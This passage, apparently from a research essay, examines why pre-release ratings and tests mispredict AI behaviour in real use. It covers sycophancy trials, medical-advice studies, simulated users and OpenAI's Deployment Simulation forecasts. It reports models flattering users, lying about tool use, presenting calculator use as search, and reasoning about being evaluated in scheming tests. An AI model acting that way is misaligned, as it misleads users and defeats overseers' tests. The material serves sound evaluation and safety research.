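OpenAI's accounts include no measurements of how the flattery affected people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both ratings and some consequences in three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

In two of the experiments, people imagined being someone in a conflict whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed people's answers, in points on seven-point scales.

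| Experiment | People | Quality of reply | Would use again | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying its stated source | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People rated the sycophantic replies higher in every experiment, and were less willing to apologise or make amends after reading them. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a sycophantic one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgement.

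A developer who trained on these quality ratings would be training the model to make people less willing to apologise. The case that this harms them is strongest for the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had judged the person to be wrong. In the live chats, some people may have been right about their own quarrels. Because the comparison model was critical, part of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions in the same session, before anyone could act on them.

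A later study addressed two of these limits by adding a neutral model and following people for three weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. The researchers had those with a chatbot hold 12 conversations on personal topics where uncritical support might do harm, such as whether to end a friendship.

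People given the sycophantic version consistently found the chatbot more helpful and felt better after talking to it than people given the neutral version. The sycophantic group also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks. By the end, they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with other people as before, and the researchers' analysis suggests that the chatbot had made other people seem less understanding by comparison.

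These effects are modest. The drop in social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and three of the study's four main outcomes showed no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above average. The fourth compared the chatbot with friends and family as preferred sources of advice. The sycophantic version narrowed the gap between them by 0.37 points, which isn't necessarily harmful. Emotional well-being did not differ between the groups. The study is much stronger evidence that ratings fail to detect such changes than that the changes are serious.

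OpenAI's first response to the GPT-4o episode included giving users more control over the model's personality. Ibrahim and colleagues tested how people use such a choice by letting 500 participants try all three versions without labels, and 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

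### How users rated disempowering conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of Anthropic's model Claude in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower the user by encouraging false beliefs, making moral judgements on the user's behalf, or taking over actions that ought to reflect the user's own values, such as writing every message to a romantic partner. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

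Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those on software development.

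These figures describe potential harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief and acted on it. In another 0.018 percent, there were signs that a user had acted against their values, such as by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. Both percentages are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chat to report how things turned out.

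Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so more generous ratings in conversations about relationships don't fully explain it.

Ratings were well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values, partly because the grading model used expressions of regret as one sign of such cases. But ratings were above average where users had adopted false beliefs. Most of those users still held the beliefs when the conversation ended, and users can't mark a conversation down for harm they haven't noticed.

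The study can't show that the disempowering content caused the higher ratings. Users might give a long, sympathetic conversation a thumbs-up for its sympathy, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The bias in user ratings also doesn't necessarily carry over to a finished model. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers in general. That reward model had been trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may be why it did better than raw user ratings would, but it didn't make disempowering answers less common.

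Developers can reduce sycophancy when they measure it directly. Anthropic studied requests for personal guidance from March and April 2026. In figures quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations, including 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. After Anthropic added training data on guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too.

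Less flattery may not make a model more popular. *When AI Gives Advice* asked experts to compare advice from several sources, and they ranked GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. GPT-4o may have given better advice in other respects, but a developer who relied on overall preference would have had little reason to switch to GPT-5.

### Whether users are the best judges

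One objection is that adults are the best judges of their own interests. If people prefer a supportive chatbot, a company that overrules them is substituting its own taste for theirs. Feeling understood is also a real benefit, and Sharma and colleagues accept that some users may truly want to defer to a model. People can also reject a chatbot's advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

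The same people can give conflicting judgements. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what support they wanted, respondents said that emotional support and reassurance mattered much more from people close to them than from an AI. Yet most people in the choice experiment wanted to continue with the chatbot that specialised in providing both. Someone may also be pleased with a message one day and regret sending it the next. A developer who wants to respect users' judgement still has to choose which of these judgements to train on, and there is a good case for giving more weight to the one users make after seeing the results.

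The objection also covers only the user's own interests. If a flattering chatbot persuades someone not to apologise, the friend who was owed the apology is also harmed but does not rate the conversation.

### Delayed ratings and longer trials

People give a delayed rating after they have had time to use a response. A developer might ask a week later whether the user followed the advice, what happened, and whether they would do the same again. This would catch the regretted message. It would be less useful when the user still believed in a conspiracy the chatbot had confirmed.

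The choice of question matters as much as the delay before asking it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. But people in the three-week trial still rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful near the end, so it would have scored higher again if they had been asked how satisfied they were with it. The downside appeared only when the researchers asked people about other parts of their lives.

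People can follow advice without benefiting from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal problem or, in the control group, about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. Without the control group, a developer could easily have taken the 76 percent as a sign of success.

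Trials like these need not be very large. A trial needs roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the drop in social satisfaction. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would require about 6,300 in each, still a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Time is a bigger obstacle, but OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so there would have been time between releases for a three-week trial of each.

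Keeping participants is harder in longer trials. Luettgau and colleagues retained about 95 percent of theirs for two to three weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people who use the companion app Character.AI, began with 1,182 participants and had 439 left after about a year. It found that companionship use predicted lower well-being, but it did not assign anyone to use the app, and the people who left may have fared differently from those who stayed.

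After a few dozen randomised trials of different updates, a developer could check whether the updates that gained the most approval in the first days also did best on later outcomes. If they did, quick ratings would be a reasonable surrogate for the later outcomes of similar updates, and the developer wouldn't have to run a year-long trial for each one. It would need to repeat the check whenever it changed what it rewarded, because a new reward signal can break the link between early approval and later outcomes, as the thumbs-up signal may have done in GPT-4o.

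## Test conditions and ordinary use

A developer could recruit representative raters, ask them the right question and still get a misleading answer, because the same person behaves differently in a test and at home. In Issues in Science and Technology, Al-Ubaydli and List distinguish a representative situation from a representative population. A situation is representative if what people do in the pilot, and the circumstances in which they do it, resemble ordinary use. Errors from an unrepresentative situation fall under *C* in the five-part sum.

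Smart thermostats are a well-measured example of predicted savings that were not detected in homes. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered for a trial. A random subset got a free smart thermostat and the rest kept their old one. Engineering models predicted that the smart thermostats would cut electricity use by 1.3 percent and gas use by 4.0 percent. Over 18 months, electricity use fell by an estimated 0.09 percent and gas use rose by 1.70 percent, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

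On average, the households' scheduled temperatures followed official energy-saving advice, but people overrode the schedule about 1.7 times a day, usually in ways that used more energy. When Brandon and colleagues compared the control group with only those households that chose efficient settings, they reproduced the engineers' predictions. That comparison doesn't prove causation, since those households may differ in other ways. The engineers had also assumed that people with an old thermostat leave it at one temperature all day, which made the new device look even better. Under Option C, they would have tested the thermostat at the settings customers actually choose as well as at the best ones.

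The benefit of a chatbot depends on its users, who decide what to tell it, how much of the answer to read and whether to act on it. A rater who is given a complete prompt and paid to read two answers carefully does not make these decisions as an ordinary user would.

### A trial of medical advice

Bean, Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how much the difference between test conditions and ordinary use matters when people ask for medical advice. According to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), they recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual sources, such as a search engine. The study used ten scenarios, with conditions such as a common cold, anaemia or gallstones. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and choose a course of action, such as seeing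 a GP or calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models directly.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

In the trial, people with a chatbot were worse at identifying conditions than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do. The control group's figures come from *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a heise news report.

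Communication between users and models failed in both directions. According to heise, the models named at least one correct condition in 65 to 73 percent of the conversations. Accuracy therefore fell by 22 to 30 points when ordinary people described the problem, and by at least another 30 points between the model's answer and the user's. The researchers examined 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that slightly different questions could produce very different answers, and that users struggled to pick out the good advice in replies that also contained bad advice.

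Exam scores predicted these results poorly. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models did better on multiple-choice questions from medical exams than people did when using the models. In some comparisons, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 percent.

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that it is somewhat misleading to say the models achieve the 94.9 percent "alone", because people with expertise probably wrote the queries. Her criticism is fair, and it also explains the gap, because the direct test measured a model with an unusually skilled user.

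The trial also differed from ordinary use because participants were acting out an illness. A person with a real headache can answer follow-up questions that a written scenario doesn't cover and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be frightened or in pain. The gap for real patients could therefore be larger or smaller than the one in the trial.

### Why simulated users missed the problem

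Recruiting people is slow, so developers often have a second language model play the user. In the Oxford trial, these simulated conversations also failed to predict how well people would do, and studies of customer-service tasks suggest why.

*τ-bench* is a set of tasks in which an AI agent helps a customer with, for example, a return or an exchange. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information up front, behaved more alike and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong. They also often rated the agent more generously than people did. A test with a simulated patient that volunteers every symptom in the doctor's scenario would miss the first half of the problem at Oxford, which was that people left out information.

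*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Switching simulators changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. A developer therefore can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulations were also least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so errors from the choice of people and from the test conditions overlap.

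### Newer models and later trials

The three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and today's are far more capable, but it is less clear that they are better at finding out what a patient hasn't mentioned. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, July 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four invented patients who began with vague, misspelled messages. One patient complained of vomiting and suggested food poisoning, and only later mentioned diabetes and a skipped insulin dose, a combination that can be life-threatening.

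In 9 of the 12 first replies, the models recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. Most replies also asked questions, but none asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medication, facts that would have changed the advice. The models objected in 8 of 9 cases once a patient announced a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep and waiting it out, so a lack of medical knowledge does not explain the early advice.

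Hua and colleagues then added a short general instruction to ask the most urgent questions first. With it, none of the 12 first replies opened with home care, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The study used four patients and one run of each, so it is a demonstration and does not give a reliable failure rate.

Better design also seems to help real users. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google's health app offered to 5,960 American adults. Two versions of a chatbot guided users through structured steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment, and a third had minimal instructions. Clinicians judged the structured conversations more comprehensive and about equally safe, and users of those versions more often felt prepared. But every group had a chatbot, and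 users answered the survey immediately afterwards, so the trial doesn't show whether people decide better with a chatbot than without one, which was the Oxford question.

Companies that already have an app can run very large trials. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users, more than ten times as many as in the Oxford study, to one of five versions of a symptom checker. It tested whether versions that ask follow-up questions reach more accurate diagnoses than a conversation the user leads.

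A larger sample doesn't solve every problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the control group may use AI anyway, and that the model may change during the study. It recommends that researchers state which people, tasks, settings and AI version their findings are meant to cover.

### When findings of harm depend on the test

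Artificial conditions can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A study in Nature Medicine reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6 percent of emergencies. The figure came from 64 responses to 16 variations on each of four cases. The model had to pick a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and the researchers told it not to ask questions.

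Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. In one asthma case, they ran each model 25 times per format. When forced to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 sent the patient to the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When allowed to answer in their own words, all three sent the patient there every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

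A fuller replication suggests that realistic tests do not vindicate the models, although this result appears to prove that they do. Fraile Navarro and colleagues took the original study's 60 basic cases, had a doctor check versions rewritten as a patient might write them, and ran six models on each format.

| Format | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
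| Original wording, forced letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's wording, free reply | 78.7% | 50% |

The 50 percent figure is less alarming than it looks because in every one of those cases the model had told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the AI judges converted to C, "within 24 to 48 hours", instead of D. In 60 percent of the free replies, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the model had asked the patient to check or report, but a test with only one turn gives the patient no chance to answer. Still, waiting until later the same day can be too slow in a severe asthma attack, so the scoring doesn't fully explain the problem.

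Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the rate is unstable. It can triple when the format changes, and part of that change comes from how someone turns prose into a score. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they have not refuted the original figure for that product.

Another reason persuasion tests could overstate harm is that the topic always comes up. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot shifts opinion on an economic policy by 10 percentage points among people whom researchers ask to discuss it. If only one user in 20 raises that policy with the chatbot, and it shifts their opinions by the same amount, the average shift across all users is half a point. A regulator who expected 10 points would overestimate the shift by a factor of 20, though half a point could still decide a close vote.

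### The same question from a personal account

A model can also behave differently in ordinary use than it does in tests. Most tests send each question to a model with no memory of earlier conversations, but a consumer product may draw on a user's past chats or search history. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, then compared the answers with those the same models gave through a developer interface.

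The models' answers varied much more across personal accounts than in the offline test. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93 percent of the time in that test and 35 percent of the time for real users. On one medical exam question, the models gave all four possible answers across real users.

Varied recommendations are acceptable, and may be the purpose of personalisation, but varied answers to a medical question are harder to defend. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose exam questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so their result doesn't measure a typical error rate. The consumer products may also have different hidden instructions from the developer interface, which would affect answers even for a new user.

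To estimate the effect of personal history on a full test, Wang and colleagues gave the models invented user profiles or samples of other people's chat histories, then asked them 514 questions from MMLU. Scores varied by up to about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Personal history is therefore unlikely to make a good model perform badly on factual questions, but it could change which of several close competitors ranks first.

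### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use if it can tell the two apart. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could do this by showing it records of its own behaviour and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests were recognisable from obvious features such as exam-style questions.

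A model that can tell whether it is being evaluated when asked may not have considered the question while working. Williams and colleagues therefore searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote as it worked. In tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, it stated that it was being evaluated for alignment in 27 percent of runs, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight or grading in 62 percent of the scheming tests and 0.12 percent of real conversations.

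Some of that reasoning is probably a response to the scenario, because a test about evading supervision leads a model to think about supervision. But a second model read the reasoning and judged that it influenced GPT-5.2's decisions much more in the alignment tests than in ordinary use. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, a good result overstates how safe it will be. The test could also understate the model's safety if the model treats the scenario as a game in which nobody can get hurt.

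### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's response to several of these problems is to build the test from real conversations. It described the method, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep everything up to and including each message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
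3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Grade each reply for known misbehaviours using fixed instructions, and freeze the resulting rates as a forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content, fabricated facts and lying about tool use, with a GPT-5 model as the grader. The sample came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and it left out several kinds of use, including business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

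The method keeps the typos, omissions and odd requests of real users and nearly eliminates the clues that a conversation is a test. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The published figures use the later forecasts, which the team made without knowing the outcomes but too late to inform the release decision. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

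### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's existing method uses "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of some type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

Three of the older method's six misses concerned extremism, where it found no unsafe replies from any of the models and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the new method would score 9 out of 10 and the older one 7 out of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extremism cases do show a real weakness of small test sets, which can contain no examples of a rare behaviour even after it has become several times more common.

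Forecasting the actual rates is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. A few forecasts were much worse. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
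|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Cases per 100,000 replies.*

Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool to do sums while presenting this as a search. The behaviour became three times as common, although the simulation had implied that it would nearly disappear. The simulation's forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

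The simplest rival forecast is that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues compared the two using a score that penalises a forecast *p* according to how surprising it makes the result, *K* cases in *N* replies:

$$\text{penalty} = -\frac{K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}$$

Deployment Simulation had a lower penalty than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher, so it showed no overall gain. A few behaviours largely determined the average, because errors on common behaviours carried larger penalties. The simulation's failure on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled its success on lying about tools.

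The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. It did worse on 6 of the 9 that changed less. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change. Compared with GPT-5.2's measured rates, the forecasts implied that eight behaviours would change by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of them moved in the expected direction. The other three, fabricated facts, calculator hacking and harassment, became more common, although the simulation had implied they would become less common. A forecast rise is worth investigating, but these results suggest that a forecast fall offers little reassurance.

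### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation is a poor copy of the product. Williams and colleagues separated these by also running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations after release. The ratio of the forecast to the actual rate is then

$$\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{actual}}} = \frac{r_{\text{old openings}}}{r_{\text{new openings}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new openings}}}{r_{\text{actual}}}$$

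where the rates with old and new openings both come from the simulation, and the forecast is the rate with old openings. Suppose a behaviour has a forecast rate of 10, a simulated rate of 12 on new openings and an actual rate of 30. Changes in what people ask would explain a factor of 1.2, and the imperfect simulation a factor of 2.5.

Most of the largest errors in the study came from the imperfect simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, a problem it has since fixed. The result is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

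This is weaker evidence about large changes in what models can do, because the four models were successive versions of one product and people probably used them in similar ways. A model that could run a user's business for a week would get requests that don't appear in old conversations.

Agents are also harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. If a model tries to delete a file, the simulation must return a plausible result without deleting anything. OpenAI had another model generate these results, using about 120,000 records of its employees' coding sessions. When a judge compared simulated sessions with real ones, it picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, after the team gave the model generating the results the original session, a copy of the code, a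 database of past results and read-only access to network services.

The simulation also stops after one reply. Early experiments with longer simulations did not improve the forecasts, but those forecasts cover only what the model writes. Because it uses real messages, Deployment Simulation could have caught the poor answers that followed incomplete descriptions in the Oxford trial, but not the cases where the model named the right condition and the user chose another.

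### Testing with public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but outside researchers can try the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to its publication in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more were correct in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

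Public conversations that are two or three years old predict misalignment rates surprisingly well. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is too loose for setting a safety limit, but it can separate behaviours that occur once in a hundred replies from those that occur once in a hundred thousand. Tests using WildChat conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, at roughly the real rate.

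Predictions were much worse for six agent-related behaviours, such as claiming to have completed a task or promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across eight kinds of misalignment, six of which are these same behaviours, so a few extreme errors probably account for much of it. One would still expect larger errors for these behaviours. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations Sheahan and Carroll used have no more than two user messages, and 3 percent contain only a greeting, so they provide little evidence about how a model behaves several hours into a coding project.

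Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but it made predictions about concealed uncertainty about three times worse, since it is harder to judge whether a model hid its doubts without knowing whether it had any.

### What measurement after release catches in time

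Premise 4 of the argument for degradation was that nothing corrects the difference between pilot and population before it does harm. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-5.4 give some idea of what correction can achieve. They covered about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release. The team calculated that its audit should detect any new kind of misalignment occurring in at least 0.003 percent of replies, or about 20 times in the sample, assuming the audit never overlooks a behaviour that appears ten times or more. The audit found no new kinds of misalignment.

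Suppose a chatbot writes 100 million replies a day. At GPT-5.4's rate, calculator hacking would occur about 35,000 times a day, or about 740,000 times in three weeks. Most of those cases would do little damage, and the developer could then retrain the model. Premise 4 is therefore weak for failures that are common, easy to see in a transcript and individually minor. Developers can also correct a failure much faster than that, as when OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update within days.

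The premise is much stronger when a single failure can't be undone. If a chatbot told people with dangerous symptoms to rest at home, a monitoring team might spot the pattern within two weeks, but some of those people would already have been harmed. Deployment Simulation also couldn't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages in OpenAI's experiments, so developers need other methods to find them.

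Some failures would go undetected however long the developer waited, because the transcript looks fine. A grader reading the Oxford conversations would have marked many as successes because the model had named the right condition, even though the user went on to draw the wrong conclusion. Only a follow-up with users, or a trial like the Oxford one, would have revealed the failure.

For failures that appear in transcripts, a developer can reduce the harm by first releasing the model to a small random share of users. In the example above, 1 percent of users would produce a million replies a day, which is more than OpenAI's sample. The developer could measure calculator hacking after about 350 cases instead of 740,000 if it graded the replies that day and was willing to stop the release.

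## Who carries out the rating and the deployment

A programme can lose its benefit when a new implementer takes over, even if the participants, places and written rules stay the same. This loss is *I* in the five-part sum. A trial in Kenyan primary schools measured it by randomly assigning which of two organisations ran the same programme.

### The same contract under two managers

Earlier trials in India and western Kenya had found that pupils learned more when a school hired an extra teacher on a short contract that it could refuse to renew. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced a plan to fund such teachers nationwide. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested the plan in 192 government schools across all eight provinces (*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, 2018). They randomly assigned 64 schools to get a contract teacher through the Ministry of Education, 64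 to get one through the charity World Vision Kenya, and 64 to get none. Both sets of teachers had identical contracts, and the same examiners tested pupils in all three groups at the end of the 17-month programme.

| Method of comparison | World Vision | Ministry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Adjusted for schools' earlier scores | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Each school compared with its own earlier scores | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

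*Effect on English and maths scores, in standard deviations.*

Bold and colleagues prefer the figures adjusted for pupils' earlier scores, in which the charity's programme worked and the ministry's had no effect. Pupils in the ministry's schools happened to have higher scores before the programme began, so comparing only final scores makes the ministry's programme look more effective than it was. The adjustment is reasonable, but without it neither effect is statistically significant, and the gap of 0.16 is significant only by a lenient test.

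Differences in the teachers' qualifications don't explain the gap. The ministry's teachers were better educated, and no recorded characteristic clearly predicted pupils' progress. World Vision may have attracted more motivated people, but Bold and colleagues think this unlikely because the charity had never run schools or employed teachers.

Administration probably explains some of the gap. The ministry's teachers waited an average of three months for their pay, while the charity's waited two, and pupils made less progress where pay came later. If that relationship is causal, the extra month of delay accounts for about a third of the gap.

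Politics may explain more. Four months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union sued and went on strike, and the government eventually gave all 18,000 permanent jobs. The deal did not cover teachers in the trial, but 38 percent of those under the ministry thought the union had represented their interests, compared with 15 percent of those under World Vision. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to worry about losing a temporary one. The gap between the two programmes was about half as large where the ministry's teachers had no recorded contact with the union or with any of the 18,000. This evidence is correlational and comes from interviews with 111 teachers. The case also shows that the effect of scaling up can depend on who runs the programme, because the expansion caused a backlash that seems to have affected only the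 ministry's.

The ministry could run a good programme. Its best version combined higher pay, hiring by district officials and training for the parents' committees that supervised the teachers, and it raised scores by about half a standard deviation. Only four schools were due to receive that version, so the estimate is very rough. The national programme dropped both the training and the renewable contracts, so it most resembled a version that had shown no benefit in the trial.

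Location mattered less. *Scaling Up What Works* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, compared effects across localities and found no reason to doubt the previous trials because of their location. Similarly, a developer who recruits raters from every country could still get poor results if the vendor manages them badly.

### From 40 contractors to 10,000

Labelling firms, their supervisors and their raters produce the preference data, and other businesses build the finished model into products.

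OpenAI's researchers could work closely with the 40 contractors who rated InstructGPT. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors rating ChatGPT's replies to real users. They read the user's message, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several replies. According to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors.

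Researchers can't answer questions from 10,000 people individually, so they rely on written guides and layers of reviewers. One guide for Project Lily asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Careful people could disagree about how warm is appropriate, and unless someone settles the question for everyone, each reviewer may enforce a different answer. Frequent revisions make this worse. A rater of Google's AI products said in a 2025 Guardian report, quoted in Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, that the guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to enforce them consistently.

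Deadlines can also tighten as the work grows. The same Guardian report, reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a rater whose time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15 within months. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Fortune (2023) reported deadlines as short as three minutes for checking some of Google's chatbot answers.

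Hurried or badly paid raters plausibly give worse ratings, but the evidence for this is thin. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that most evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. The press reports also rely on a few workers, who may have spoken to journalists because their experience was unusually bad.

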